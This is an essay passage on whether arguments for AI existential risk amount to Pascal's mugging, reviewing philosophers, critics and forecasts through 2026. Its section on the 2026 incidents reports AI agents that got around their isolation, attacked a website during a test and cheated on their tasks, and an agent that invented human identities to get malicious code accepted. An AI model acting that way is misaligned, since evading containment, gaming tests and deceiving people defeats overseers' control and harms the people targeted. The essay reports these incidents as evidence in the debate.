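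The first part of the answer was that the traveller has not shown that paying him is the best way to save all those lives. A bed net might save a child who grows up to discover the other dimension and rescue everybody in it. That is absurd, but not clearly less likely than the traveller's story. The same child might grow up to prevent human extinction, but people who work directly on preventing it have a better chance. This distinguishes the traveller's appeal from the case for working to prevent extinction, provided that such work does more good than harm. In 2012 Karnofsky had denied that this was true of MIRI's work.

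The writer thought the deeper problem was that, once donors count outlandish possibilities, even the expected value of buying bed nets swings wildly between positive and negative without converging. De Blanc had proved a similar result about idealised agents in 2007. Expected value reasoning therefore needs some repair, such as ignoring probabilities below a threshold or bounding the utility function. Only some of these repairs defeat the case for longtermism, and all of them are controversial.

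The main defence was that a repair strict enough to rule out longtermist projects usually rules out ordinary precautions too. Wearing a seat belt on a 100-mile drive has about a one-in-a-million chance of saving the driver's life. Engineers spend heavily to lower a nuclear plant's yearly chance of core damage from about one in 100,000 to one in 10 million. Estimates of the chance that one more researcher at MIRI would avert a catastrophe ran from one in 10,000 to one in 100 million. A threshold that excluded most of that range would also exclude some of the engineers' work.

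Bounding the utility function has a similar difficulty. It would be suspiciously convenient if helping ten billion people were almost ten billion times as good as helping one, while helping 10^40 people were only a hundred times as good as helping ten billion. A function that levels off more smoothly would also reduce the value of voting in a national election.

The comparison with seat belts is weaker than it looks, because nobody can repeat the attempt to prevent an AI catastrophe millions of times. Millions of drivers wear seat belts, so the habit is certain to save lives even though it makes no difference on nearly every trip. One reader suggested considering all the money humanity might spend. If a $7,000 grant has a one-in-10-million chance of preventing extinction, then $70 billion pays for ten million such grants, and together they have a good chance of success. If each grant has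 a one-in-a-trillion chance, the same $70 billion will almost certainly achieve nothing. Yudkowsky had reached much the same view in 2013, when he said that his rule applied to whole projects and not to single contributions.

The writer concluded that it was naive to call longtermists victims of Pascal's mugging, and equally naive to say that they would be right to act on a one-in-a-quadrillion chance. A critic who thinks their real chance is 10^−20 should call them overconfident, since the dispute is then about facts, not how to handle small probabilities. That describes many disputes fairly, but the longtermist must still defend the higher figure. The philosopher Petra Kosonen also argued, according to the *Summary* of her *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, that people can protect themselves from the mugger by discounting small probabilities without giving up longtermism.

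### The mugger asks for a pint

Dylan Balfour updated the Pascal's mugging story in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a dialogue published in *Utilitas* in 2021. A stranger in a pub asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint and hands him extracts from Bostrom, Beckstead and the philosopher Toby Ord about the size of the future. Pascal suspects a forgery, but he checks the papers online and finds they are genuine.

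They persuade him that the Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years. If it supports a billion people at a time, about ten quadrillion (10^16) people could live in that period. The stranger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. The brewery that makes Pascal's beer also develops vaccines, and it is the only laboratory close to a cure. But the brewery is £2 short on its electricity bill, and the supplier will cut off its power unless someone buys another pint.

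Pascal gives the plague a probability of one in a billion. He thinks that if the plague is real, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the pint will stop it. The stranger does the multiplication:

10^−9 × 10^−6 = 10^−15

10^−15 × 10^16 = 10 lives

Pascal objects that there is a 99 per cent chance humanity would die out later anyway, which cuts the value of the pint to 0.1 lives. The stranger calls this two hundred days, but a tenth of a 20,000-day life is 2,000 days. At MacAskill's 2015 estimate of $3,400 to save a life, £2 spent on bed nets would save less than a thousandth of a life, so Pascal buys the pint.

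Balfour called this mugging "more insidious" than Bostrom's because it relies on plausible facts about the future and on realistic probabilities. Unlike Bostrom's mugger, the stranger takes the stakes from published research, so Pascal cannot complain that someone invented them to get his money.

Fixed stakes also make it easier for Pascal to refuse. The stranger can't raise the number of future people, so Pascal can turn him down if the probability is low enough, and one in a million seems too high for the story about the brewery. For the story to be true, the brewery must make vaccines, be the only laboratory that can finish in time, be short by exactly the price of a pint, face immediate disconnection, and have no other customer. If each of these has a one-in-a-hundred chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is one in ten billion. The pint is then worth about 0.00001 lives,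 or five hours of one person's life, and the same money would do far more good if spent on bed nets.

But the stranger has a second argument, which doesn't depend on his honesty. He tells Pascal that from now on the future of humanity will mug him at every waking moment, because everything he does has some tiny chance of causing extinction. If he drives to a shop near a diplomatic building, he might crash into an envoy who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal replies with an equally far-fetched story about the other shop, whose bright orange packaging might make some future leader irritable and rash. Pascal suggests that the two stories balance. The stranger gives much the same answer as Yudkowsky in 2007, that the slightest difference between them is enough to decide what to do.

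Pascal values saving humanity at about 10^14 lives, after allowing for later extinction, and an hour at about two millionths of a life. A difference of only two in 10^20 in the risk of extinction would therefore justify an extra hour of driving. The stranger says that such calculations might even require murder.

In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argued that for trivial choices, such as where to go shopping, the unpredictable effects on the far future plausibly cancel in expectation, since nobody has any idea which choice will turn out better. Funding AI safety research is different because it has an intended effect, and they thought it too pessimistic to say that the research is as likely to backfire as to work.

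This answer works when the evidence is balanced, because Pascal then has no reason to expect one shop to be safer. It fails once he learns something relevant, such as that an envoy does use that road. Avram Hiller and Ali Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, proposed a "many muggers" response modelled on the many-gods objection to the Wager. They argue that Pascal may discount a tiny chance of a great reward that someone has brought to his attention, provided many other chances are symmetrical with it. This condition matters for AI safety because a longtermist can deny that the alternatives are symmetrical.

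### Greaves and MacAskill's numbers

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* defends a stronger claim than longtermism itself. Greaves and MacAskill, who worked at Oxford, argued that in the most important decisions people face today, the effects on the far future matter most. They thought any reasonable estimate of the number of future beings was at least 10^24. But they sympathised with readers who worried the argument would then rest "purely" on tiny probabilities of speculative scenarios, so they repeated their calculations with two much lower figures. The lower, 10^14, assumes that nobody ever settles space and there are no digital minds.

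Their benchmark was bed nets, which save 0.025 lives per $100. They compared these with the expected benefits of spending $100 in other ways:

| Use of $100 | 10^24 future beings | 10^18 | 10^14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bed nets (near-term lives) | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preparing for pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |

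AI safety is the only one of the three that still beats bed nets at 10^14, and it does so by a factor of 4,000. It is also the one with the least evidence behind it. Astronomers have estimated how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the scientists who studied pandemics had some data to work with, although their estimates of extinction risk ranged from one in 600,000 to one in 50 per century. For AI safety, Greaves and MacAskill admitted that there was "no hard quantitative evidence". They noted that experts tended to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1 to 10 per cent, and used 0.1 per cent to be cautious. They then estimated that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would avert at least 1 per cent of those catastrophes:

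0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

That is a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. The surveys give some support to the first number, but the second, which is about whether the money would help, is the paper's own estimate.

*Against longtermism*, a critique of the 2020 draft, predicted that this reasoning could destroy the effective altruism movement, because "by fiddling with the numbers" someone could use it to take funding away from any charity. The concern has some merit. With 10^24 future beings, AI safety beats bed nets as long as $1 billion lowers the risk by at least 2.5 × 10^−19, so Greaves and MacAskill's estimate could be 40 trillion times too high without changing the result. With 10^14, the estimate could be up to 4,000 times too high, which is still a wide margin but one a sceptic can dispute.

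Greaves and MacAskill gave an example of figures under which their argument would fail. If there will be 10^14 future people, the risk from AI is 0.001 per cent, and $1 billion removes 0.001 per cent of that risk, then spending $100 saves only 0.001 lives. They considered this combination of figures unreasonable but acknowledged that the issue was contentious.

*A case against strong longtermism* raised a different objection, that projects with clear feedback are more likely to succeed than speculative ones that depend on simple expected value calculations. It added that the best way to improve the far future is often to pursue nearer goals. Neither point depends on rejecting small probabilities as such. Karnofsky had similar worries in 2011.

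### What they conceded about fanaticism

Greaves and MacAskill discussed the mugging problem as "fanaticism", which in decision theory means preferring a tiny chance of a large enough good to the certainty of a modest one. They asked readers to choose between saving a thousand people for certain and taking a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion (10^18). The gamble saves a million people in expectation, but it will almost certainly save nobody, and the thousand will die. They agreed that it seems at least permissible to save the thousand, and cited Bostrom's dialogue as a similar case.

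They called this one of the most plausible ways their argument might fail, and said nobody could yet settle the question with confidence. In their conclusion they listed it among the argument's three weakest points, along with the cost-effectiveness numbers and cluelessness about the effects of our actions. A *Summary* from the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research centre that issued the paper, says they considered it one of the most pressing objections to strong longtermism. They conceded much more than MIRI had in 2015, when it answered the charge by saying that catastrophe was likely.

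They first replied that every way of avoiding fanaticism might have unacceptable consequences. They relied on an argument by Beckstead and Teruji Thomas that moves from a certain benefit to a long shot in small steps, each of which slightly lowers the chance of winning and enormously increases the prize. If each step lowers the probability by 1 per cent and makes the prize ten times as good, every trade looks attractive, but after about 2,750 of them the probability is one in a trillion. Anyone who accepts every trade, and whose preferences are consistent from one step to the next, has to prefer the long shot to the certain benefit.

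To avoid this, a person has to refuse a trade at some point. Beckstead and Thomas called such a person "timid", because at that point no prize, however large, makes up for even a very small loss of probability. They showed that timidity leads to extreme caution in some cases, and in others makes a choice depend on distant events that the choice cannot affect.

The argument shows that the mugger is a problem for everyone who wants a consistent theory of choice. This helps longtermists somewhat, because their critics have no problem-free alternative to expected value. But showing that every option has an absurd consequence doesn't settle which one to accept, and a critic could still find timidity easier to accept than handing over the wallet.

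The second reply was that the probabilities aren't small enough for the charge to apply. People wear helmets and seat belts to reduce risks of about one in a million, which is the risk of dying from cycling 35 miles or driving 500. A one-in-100,000 chance of averting an AI catastrophe is ten times as large, so a society that spends $1 billion on it is not fanatical.

Greaves and MacAskill granted that this works less well for individuals. They calculated that a philanthropist who gives $10,000 would lower the risk by about one in ten billion, and they could find almost no everyday decision that relies on so small a chance. (This figure uses their earlier assumption that $1 billion buys the one-in-100,000 reduction. Here they wrote $10 billion, which would make it one in 100 billion.) The probabilities might therefore be "problematically small on the individual level, but not at the social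 level". The 2015 conversation at Google had been about the probability at the individual level.

Still, a rule that lets each donor ignore a one-in-ten-billion chance could leave a project unfunded even though the donors agree society should fund it. Raising the $1 billion takes 100,000 donors giving $10,000 each, and the rule would let all of them refuse. Greaves and MacAskill thought intuitions about society as a whole were more trustworthy than intuitions about very small probabilities, and tentatively concluded that fanaticism did not defeat their case.

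### Planning for mistakes

In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Jeffrey Sanford Russell (2022) considered whether people's mistakes about small probabilities are a reason to discount such estimates. His dialogue takes place just after Bostrom's. Pascal tells his friend Arnauld about the wonderful bargain he has made, Arnauld warns him that a gang is robbing people who maximise expected utility, and the two plan for the next mugger.

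In their simplest model, half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, but Pascal can't tell which kind he has met. Whatever he guesses, the chance that the mugger is honest averages about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger promises a reward that, if Pascal's guess is right, is worth 1.5 times his wallet. If Pascal guesses the higher chance, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^16 happy days. That offer is actually worth about 0.75 wallets, so Pascal should refuse. If he guesses the lower chance, the mugger promises 1.5 × 10^20 days, and the offer is worth about 7,500 wallets. Pascal should therefore turn away muggers who seem honest and pay those who seem especially dishonest.

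Arnauld also gives a reason to expect overestimates. Someone who is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low will be too high on average, because the upward errors are larger. (The average of 10^−16, 10^−15 and 10^−14 is well above 10^−15.) Pascal should allow for this when he plans, but the allowance is always finite, so a mugger can overcome it by offering more. Karnofsky's 2011 formula gave a different result because it assumed the error grows with the size of the claim. In Russell's model, Pascal's error is about the mugger's honesty, and it doesn't grow when the mugger promises more happy days.

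Arnauld then imagines people of the twenty-first century who must choose between nets that protect children from deadly fevers and "magical machines" that might help far more people. He points out that nobody is trying to exploit them and that they are only doing their best to estimate how much good they can do. A finite discount could change their decision, because no mugger will respond by raising the stakes. If they have overestimated the chance that the machines will work by a factor of a million, correcting the mistake may well lead them to choose the nets.

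### The weaker claim, and people alive now

By the time MacAskill published *What We Owe the Future* in August 2022, he was publicly defending a weaker claim. In an interview with 80,000 Hours about the book, he separated longtermism, which makes the long-term future one important priority, from strong longtermism, which makes it the most important one. He was very confident of the first but "less happy to stand up in public and defend" the second, which he called much more controversial. He also thought the difference mattered little in practice for the moment. He said society spent perhaps 0.1 per cent of its resources on safeguarding future generations, and he would be very happy if that rose to 1 per cent.

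MacAskill did not give Pascal's mugging as a reason for the change, but his weaker claim is less vulnerable to that objection. Matthews had objected to putting extinction ahead of every other cause, and MacAskill was no longer asking for that. He also used smaller numbers. If humanity lasts as long as a typical mammal species, he said, there will be about 1,000 future people for every person alive today. That comes to about eight trillion people, and with the paper's figures for AI, $100 would save about eight of them in expectation, which is still some 300 times as many as it would save if spent on bed nets.

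Advocates could also leave future people out altogether, as Beckstead had in his 2010 reply to Karnofsky. For simplicity, suppose that an AI catastrophe would kill everyone now alive, about 7.9 billion people in 2021. On Greaves and MacAskill's cautious figures, $1 billion then saves 79,000 lives in expectation:

7,900,000,000 × 0.00001 = 79,000

That is about 0.008 lives per $100, or a third of what bed nets save. The cautious case for AI safety therefore depends on counting future people, but only a few times as many as are alive now, which is far fewer than 10^24. If the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent, the median answer in a survey of 352 AI researchers that the paper cites, $100 spent on AI safety saves about 0.4 living people, some 16 times as many as bed nets. AI safety and bed nets save the same number of living people per dollar when the chance of catastrophe is about 0.3 per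 cent.

An advocate who accepts the survey can therefore make the case to people who do not care about longtermism. But the size of the future then no longer makes up for errors in the estimates. If $1 billion averts only one catastrophe in 2,000 instead of one in 100, bed nets are again the better use of the money, even if the chance of catastrophe is 5 per cent.

In the interview, MacAskill mentioned one project that avoids much of this difficulty. Lamps that emit far-UVC, a narrow band of ultraviolet light, might sterilise the air in a room and stop the worst pandemics. He stressed that the technology was at a very early stage, but said that if it worked it would also prevent ordinary respiratory diseases, "just as a bonus". That would benefit people alive now even if nobody ever released a plague.

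## Since 2023: the charge in the public debate on AI policy

Nine months after MacAskill's book came out, the warning about AI reached many people who had never heard of longtermism. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its hundreds of signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, then the two most-cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which build some of the most powerful AI systems. Another open letter, in favour of a pause in AI experiments, had appeared shortly before.

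Until 2023, people who made the Pascal's mugging charge had mostly been arguing about where donors should send their money, but now they were arguing about laws. Pascal gives up his own money, as does a donor to MIRI, but a government that restricts AI puts burdens on other people, including those who think the danger is imaginary. That is a good reason to ask for better evidence. But a law can bind every company that builds advanced AI, so it may have a much better chance of preventing a catastrophe than a $1,000 donation.

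The signatories gave no probability of extinction. One might have thought it likely, while another thought it unlikely but still far too probable to ignore. Critics therefore had to decide for themselves roughly what probability, if any, the signatories had in mind.

### Narayanan and Kapoor

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, published that summer, that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity. They objected to officials using such forecasts to justify restrictions, but not to academics or companies making them.

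Forecasters can sometimes count similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents, but nothing in the past resembles losing control of a superhuman AI. They can also calculate from a theory. Astronomers use observations of thousands of small asteroid impacts to work out how often large ones happen, and data from nuclear tests to help estimate how big an impact would darken the skies and ruin harvests. Nobody has a comparable theory of how technology and governments will develop. Forecasters of AI risk are therefore left with personal judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor called the resulting estimates "feelings dressed up as numbers".

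Their main example was a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in late 2022. For months, AI experts and experts in forecasting tried to persuade one another about existential risks, including the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Few of them changed their minds. The last column below multiplies each group's median estimate by eight billion people:

| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | Expected deaths at the median |
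|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% | 240 million |
| Forecasting experts | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% | 30 million |

Both medians are far higher than the probabilities in Pascal's mugging. But the top of one group's range is at least a hundred times the bottom of the other's, and Narayanan and Kapoor saw no way to tell who was right.

They did not think a forecaster's record could settle it. They compared two forecasters who both know the true probability of everything they forecast, but one never gives a figure below 1 per cent. They calculated that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95 per cent sure that the better forecaster would come out ahead under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. Someone who says 1 per cent when the true probability is one in a million can therefore keep an excellent record. They suspected this kind of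 error was common, because people who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting.

Near the end, under the heading "Beware Pascal's wager", they wrote that some people give extinction an "unfathomably large negative value" because it would prevent every future life, physical or simulated. Preventing it would then be everyone's top priority all the time. This reminded them of the Wager, and they thought the idea had "a powerful hold" on the AI safety community, although they were glad that policymakers paid little attention to infinities.

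That is a fair description of the reasoning in *Astronomical Waste*. But Narayanan and Kapoor also conceded that the case for drastic policies doesn't need this reasoning. With billions of living people at stake, they wrote, even a 1 per cent risk would imply that governments should spend far more on prevention and consider "draconian measures such as stopping AI development". They accepted multiplying the probability by the number of lives at stake, but rejected the 1 per cent estimate. In their version of the charge, the probability is unknowable, and what people are asked to hand over, like the wallet in Pascal's mugging, is the freedom to develop AI and to release models that anyone can download and modify.

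Karnofsky had also complained about rough estimates, but Narayanan and Kapoor had a further reason for rejecting them. They held that a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Unlike a donor who follows a hunch, an official who acts on a probability has to be able to explain it to the people who lose out as a result.

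One reader asked whether uncertainty counts against both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor had said that restricting AI development was unnecessary and would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. They left their argument for it to a later essay. Their general answer was that people who want to restrict others must justify their estimates first. That is a reasonable rule for assigning the burden of proof, but it gives a government no information about the danger, and a government that waits for proof is also taking a risk.

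Narayanan and Kapoor did not entirely avoid numbers either. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, had called herself an optimist because she put the probability of catastrophe at only 15 per cent. They remarked that this was about a thousand times higher than any figure they would comfortably call optimistic, which implies that an optimist's figure is about 0.015 per cent. If the catastrophe is extinction, a 0.015 per cent chance still means 1.2 million expected deaths among people now alive, enough to justify some precautions.

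The podcast Doom Debates, in *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), responded within days that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay showed "a simple misunderstanding of the basics of Bayesian epistemology". For a Bayesian, a probability expresses how strongly someone believes a claim, so it does not require a long series of similar events. Narayanan and Kapoor had agreed that nothing was wrong in principle with giving a unique event a probability, but objected that these particular probabilities lacked the justification a law needs.

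Another reader argued that even with better forecasts of catastrophe, a government would struggle to know how much a policy would lower the risk, because it would need some idea of what would happen without the policy. That is easy with asteroids, which arrive whether or not anyone tries to stop them. But companies already try to make AI controllable because customers want products that follow instructions, so it is hard to separate ordinary product development from the prevention of catastrophe.

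### Doctorow and Bengio

The novelist and technology critic Cory Doctorow doubted the danger itself. In April 2026 he appeared on a panel in Montreal with Bengio, who had started LawZero, an initiative to create safe and open AI as an international public good. Doctorow described the evening in *A Pascal's Wager for AI Doomers* (2026), published on his site, Pluralistic, on 16 April. By his account, Bengio insisted several times that the mere possibility of superhuman AI doing terrible things made it wildly irresponsible not to take precautions. This struck Doctorow as "an AI-inflected version of Pascal's wager", though he did not say so on stage.

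Doctorow objected by asking, "how do you know when you've lost?" He estimated that people had already spent more than $1.4 trillion trying to build a superhuman AI without succeeding. Sam Altman, OpenAI's head, wanted another $2 trillion to $3 trillion, and Elon Musk talked of surrounding the sun with solar collectors. Doctorow wrote that if all that failed, believers could always say they needed a second sun, or a two-thousand-and-first.

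This objection works well against an investor who treats every failure as a reason to spend more. It works less well against Bengio, because companies spent the money on building AI, while he asked for protection from it. If the companies fail, his precautions will turn out to have been unnecessary, but the failure will not give him a reason to spend more. A version of the objection does apply to regulation, since people who live under a burdensome law can fairly ask what evidence would lead its supporters to repeal it.

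Doctorow's description of Bengio also supports two readings. In one, Bengio argues from a bare possibility, much like the argument about a killer bacterium that Stich criticised in 1978. But Doctorow called Bengio "very certain" that AI was about to become superhuman and do "horrible things" unless people got a handle on it, which is not a bet on a remote possibility.

Doctorow did not believe that present methods would lead to intelligence, and he called worrying about it "at best a distraction and at worst a cynical marketing ploy". He considered the probability close to zero and objected mainly that the worry took up attention. He thought people should worry about limited liability companies, which he described as artificial life forms that had already escaped control, and about AI salesmen who persuade bosses to replace workers with software that can't do their jobs.

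He ended with an offer to people who wanted international digital public goods to guard against a future AI. They should first help build the ones needed to escape the power of American technology companies, and if the "evil god" still loomed after that, he would help fight it. The offer avoids much of the dispute about probabilities, because the work would be worth doing even if superhuman AI never arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly recommended policies that would do some good even if the risk were negligible. But such policies cannot replace every precaution. Free software does little to stop a company from training a dangerous model, and a treaty that stopped it would be expensive if the danger turned out to be imaginary.

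The linguist Emily Bender made a complaint like Doctorow's on the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. She said a speaker had jumped from a possibility that scared him to "this thing is happening and we have to prevent it". An estimate of the probability would supply the step missing from such an argument. Critics who consider every estimate meaningless rule that out, so they need some other account of when a government may act on a danger it can't measure.

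### A book without a small probability

Yudkowsky had spent years telling colleagues not to argue from small chances. In 2025 he and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that a superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. According to Vox's review, *The AI doomers are not making an argument. They’re selling a worldview*, Yudkowsky has put the odds at 99.5 per cent and Soares puts them above 95. Soares objected even to the word "risk", saying that people in a car heading for a cliff stop the car rather than discuss "gravity risk".

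The two authors wanted governments to stop all efforts to build superhuman AI, by bombing data centres if necessary. They demanded far more than the mugger's five dollars, but they justified it by a high probability of catastrophe. Yudkowsky's answer to the charge was therefore the same as in 2011, except that he now gave a higher probability.

Reviewers had other objections. The Vox reviewer, who had trained in philosophy, found many of the arguments alarmingly compelling, but also those for the opposing view, that AI is a normal technology to which society can adapt. Each side seemed to have a whole worldview, with assumptions and values that an outsider might not notice. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* called the book's thesis an extraordinary claim that required extraordinary evidence, and said the book offered "a daisy chain of thought experiments" instead. The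 sacrifice at issue was the AI progress that the book's proposal would outlaw. LessWrong readers had asked for evidence in much the same way in 2010, when one of them spoke of castles in the air.

A reader may reject the 99.5 per cent estimate and still act on a fraction of it, as in the "Pascal scam" that a critic described in 2013. Whether it is a scam depends on how small the reader's own estimate is. A 1 per cent chance of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among people alive today, while a one-in-a-billion chance means eight, too few to justify stopping a whole industry.

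### Brennan's reply

The blogger Ozy Brennan answered the charge directly. Brennan, in *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager*, agreed with much of what critics said about tiny probabilities. Some "very silly people", on this account, had argued that a one-in-a-sextillion chance of helping septillions of future beings was the most important thing anyone could work on. The sum is easy:

10^−21 × 10^24 = 1,000

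But people reason badly about such small numbers. Someone who takes a one-in-a-sextillion chance seriously must also consider that making a stranger late home from work might lead him to father a saint, or that human extinction might make room for a species of blissful crabs. Brennan added that the option with the highest estimated value is often the one people have overestimated most, a problem called the optimizer's curse. The likely error is larger for more speculative options. Karnofsky's 2011 adjustment was based on a similar idea.

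Brennan argued that AI safety workers were not reasoning in this way, because none of them named a minute chance of extinction and then appealed to the size of the future. When asked for the chance that humanity would go extinct within ten years, they gave answers such as 10, 20 or 50 per cent, and sometimes 99. If a library gives away ice cream one day a week and a friend can't remember which day, going to look is not a Pascalian gamble. Brennan's own figure, given reluctantly, was perhaps 1 per cent. About 1 per cent of people have red hair, and people don't treat that as too unlikely to think about.

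This answers anyone who accuses those workers of relying on minute probabilities of catastrophe, but it does not answer Narayanan and Kapoor. The chance of ice cream is one in seven because there are seven days in a week, and people can count redheads, but nobody can count worlds that built superhuman AI.

Brennan had a better argument against Narayanan and Kapoor, which compared AI with other technologies. Engineers who work on malaria vaccines or sodium-ion batteries would laugh if someone asked whether their product might kill everyone on Earth, but many AI researchers don't laugh when asked about AI. Even if the percentages these researchers give for that risk are only feelings, the difference needs an explanation. The danger might be real, or AI might attract people who like making grand predictions, as Narayanan and Kapoor suspected. Either explanation would set AI apart from batteries,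 but only the first supports regulating it more strictly.

Brennan concluded from this comparison that people should develop a technology without heavy oversight only if they know for certain that it won't cause extinction. Taken literally, this rule is open to the charge of Pascal's mugging, because it demands heavy oversight even when the chance of extinction is tiny. Nobody is certain about anything, and Brennan had just said that most technologies have a "truly Pascalian" chance of causing extinction. The argument doesn't need the rule, because a 1 per cent chance of losing eight billion people is enough to justify heavy oversight.

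Brennan also compared critics of AI regulation with companies that used uncertainty about climate change as an excuse to do nothing. Waiting for certainty can mean waiting too long, but climate scientists had a physical theory and measurements, which Narayanan and Kapoor said were missing for AI.

One reader, who worked in AI safety and sympathised with the reply, pointed out that even if the risk is large, a typical person may be able to change it only by a vanishingly small amount, which the reply had not addressed.

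### Can a survey answer the charge?

Advocates often defend their probabilities by citing other people who share them. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (October 2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving put the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 per cent. He was giving his own view, as were the people Brennan had asked. A survey at least includes people who were not selected for being alarmed.

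In *AI has the worst sales pitch I've ever seen*, the economics blogger Noah Smith (2026) cited a survey from 2023. He reported that about a third of some 800 published AI researchers put the chance of human extinction or a similar outcome at 10 per cent or higher. He also cited the views of company heads. Altman once said about 2 per cent, and later said only that the risk was "big enough to take seriously". Dario Amodei of Anthropic has repeatedly said 25 per cent, and once 10, though his figure covers things going "really, really badly" as well as the end of humanity. The tournament that Narayanan and Kapoor discussed took place a year before the survey, and its forecasting experts were much less worried.

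These figures refute the claim that everyone concerned about AI privately thinks the danger is minute, but they are much weaker evidence against the claim that the numbers are meaningless. The average of 800 guesses is still a guess, and asking more people makes it more precise without making it more accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor had already written that collecting researchers' numbers and presenting the total was "misinformative", and that policymakers should ignore it.

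They may have gone too far. A survey can show officials that worry about extinction extends well beyond a few activists, which is a reason to examine the arguments but not a substitute for them. The sceptical forecasts are no substitute either, since a median of 0.38 per cent has no better theory behind it than a median of 3 per cent. A government that ignores both has to rely on other evidence, such as how AI systems behave in tests.

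Smith also asked why anyone would build something they thought had a 25 per cent chance of destroying their species. One reason he gave was that some AI builders hope it will make them immortal if it doesn't kill them. That is a bet on an enormous reward, so the comparison with Pascal can apply to the companies as well as to their critics. Doctorow's complaint about the endless search for a god in the machine fits the builders better than their critics.

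### The incidents of 2026

By the time Irving wrote, people had new evidence to argue about. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked the website Hugging Face during a test of hacking ability. The research organisation METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. They had also worked out a general method of cheating on their tasks. In a separate test at Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent invented several human identities to persuade a real programmer to accept malicious code.

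The technology site Techdirt published Glyn Moody's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (9 September 2026) under the line "from the *Pascal's-AI-wager* dept". Moody objected to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person, but he did not play down the incidents he described, and he found it worrying that agents had impersonated humans, including a website's administrator. The label fits the report poorly, because people had watched these events happen and could read the logs, whereas the mugger offers no evidence beyond his word.

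In Techdirt, Moody also quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, as saying that, compared with the cheating seen six months earlier, the incident felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. She was comparing how serious the events were, but readers could easily mistake the figure for a 50 per cent probability of disaster.

How much such evidence should change someone's estimate of the risk depends partly on where they started. Suppose agents are three times as likely to behave like this in a world where AI ends in catastrophe as in a world where it doesn't. Someone who began at 10 per cent should then move to 25 per cent, someone who began at 1 per cent to about 3 per cent, and someone who began at one in a billion to about three in a billion. The incidents can therefore strengthen the case for people who already took the danger seriously without converting a firm sceptic.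 The factor of three is invented, and nobody has a good way to measure the real one.

In *The 'War Games' Problem*, published in Homeland Security News Wire, a law scholar read the same events differently. Computer scientists have known for decades that software pursuing a fixed objective will use any means its makers have failed to rule out. The scholar concluded that the companies could have kept control. This makes catastrophe look less inevitable, but it is not very comforting, because the break-ins happened even though the companies knew about the problem.

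Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* shows how the incidents could partly persuade a sceptic. The writer complained that the "rationalist" subculture spends much of its time imagining future extinctions about which "no one really has any idea", and noted that a slowdown would benefit the leading companies financially. Yet the writer did not dismiss safety worries, because agents often did things that their programmers could neither predict nor accept. On this view, the probability of extinction is unknowable and largely irrelevant, since the agents are already a reason for caution.

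The mathematician Timothy Gowers took the incident as one reason to think again. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, admitted that he had long relied on the first objections that came to mind, and that he had been too lazy to read about the more disturbing aspects of the Hugging Face attack. He had agreed to advise an institute for mathematical work on AI safety founded by Jacob Tsimerman, who had signed the 2023 statement and won a Fields Medal in 2026. Gowers was unsure how much he ought to worry. But if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 per cent, he wrote, that would save more than eight million lives in expectation:

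0.001 × 8,200,000,000 = 8,200,000

Gowers counted only people now alive, and his 0.1 per cent is far above the usual range for the charge. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a probability of about 10^−10, ten million times smaller than his, might count as Pascalian. But Gowers presented the reduction only as a hypothetical and gave no reason to think that mathematicians could achieve it. If the reduction were a thousand times smaller, their work would still save about 8,200 lives in expectation. Karnofsky's old question, whether there is any good evidence that the work will help, applies to this smaller figure too. According to Gowers, Tsimerman thought that an international treaty to slow AI would probably do far more than the mathematicians' work.

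### The call to slow down

In September 2026 Amodei, who ran one of the leading AI companies, proposed that the industry slow its progress. Fifteen years earlier he had written up the formula for Karnofsky's Bayesian adjustment. His own estimate of the danger from AI was too high for the charge of Pascal's mugging to apply easily.

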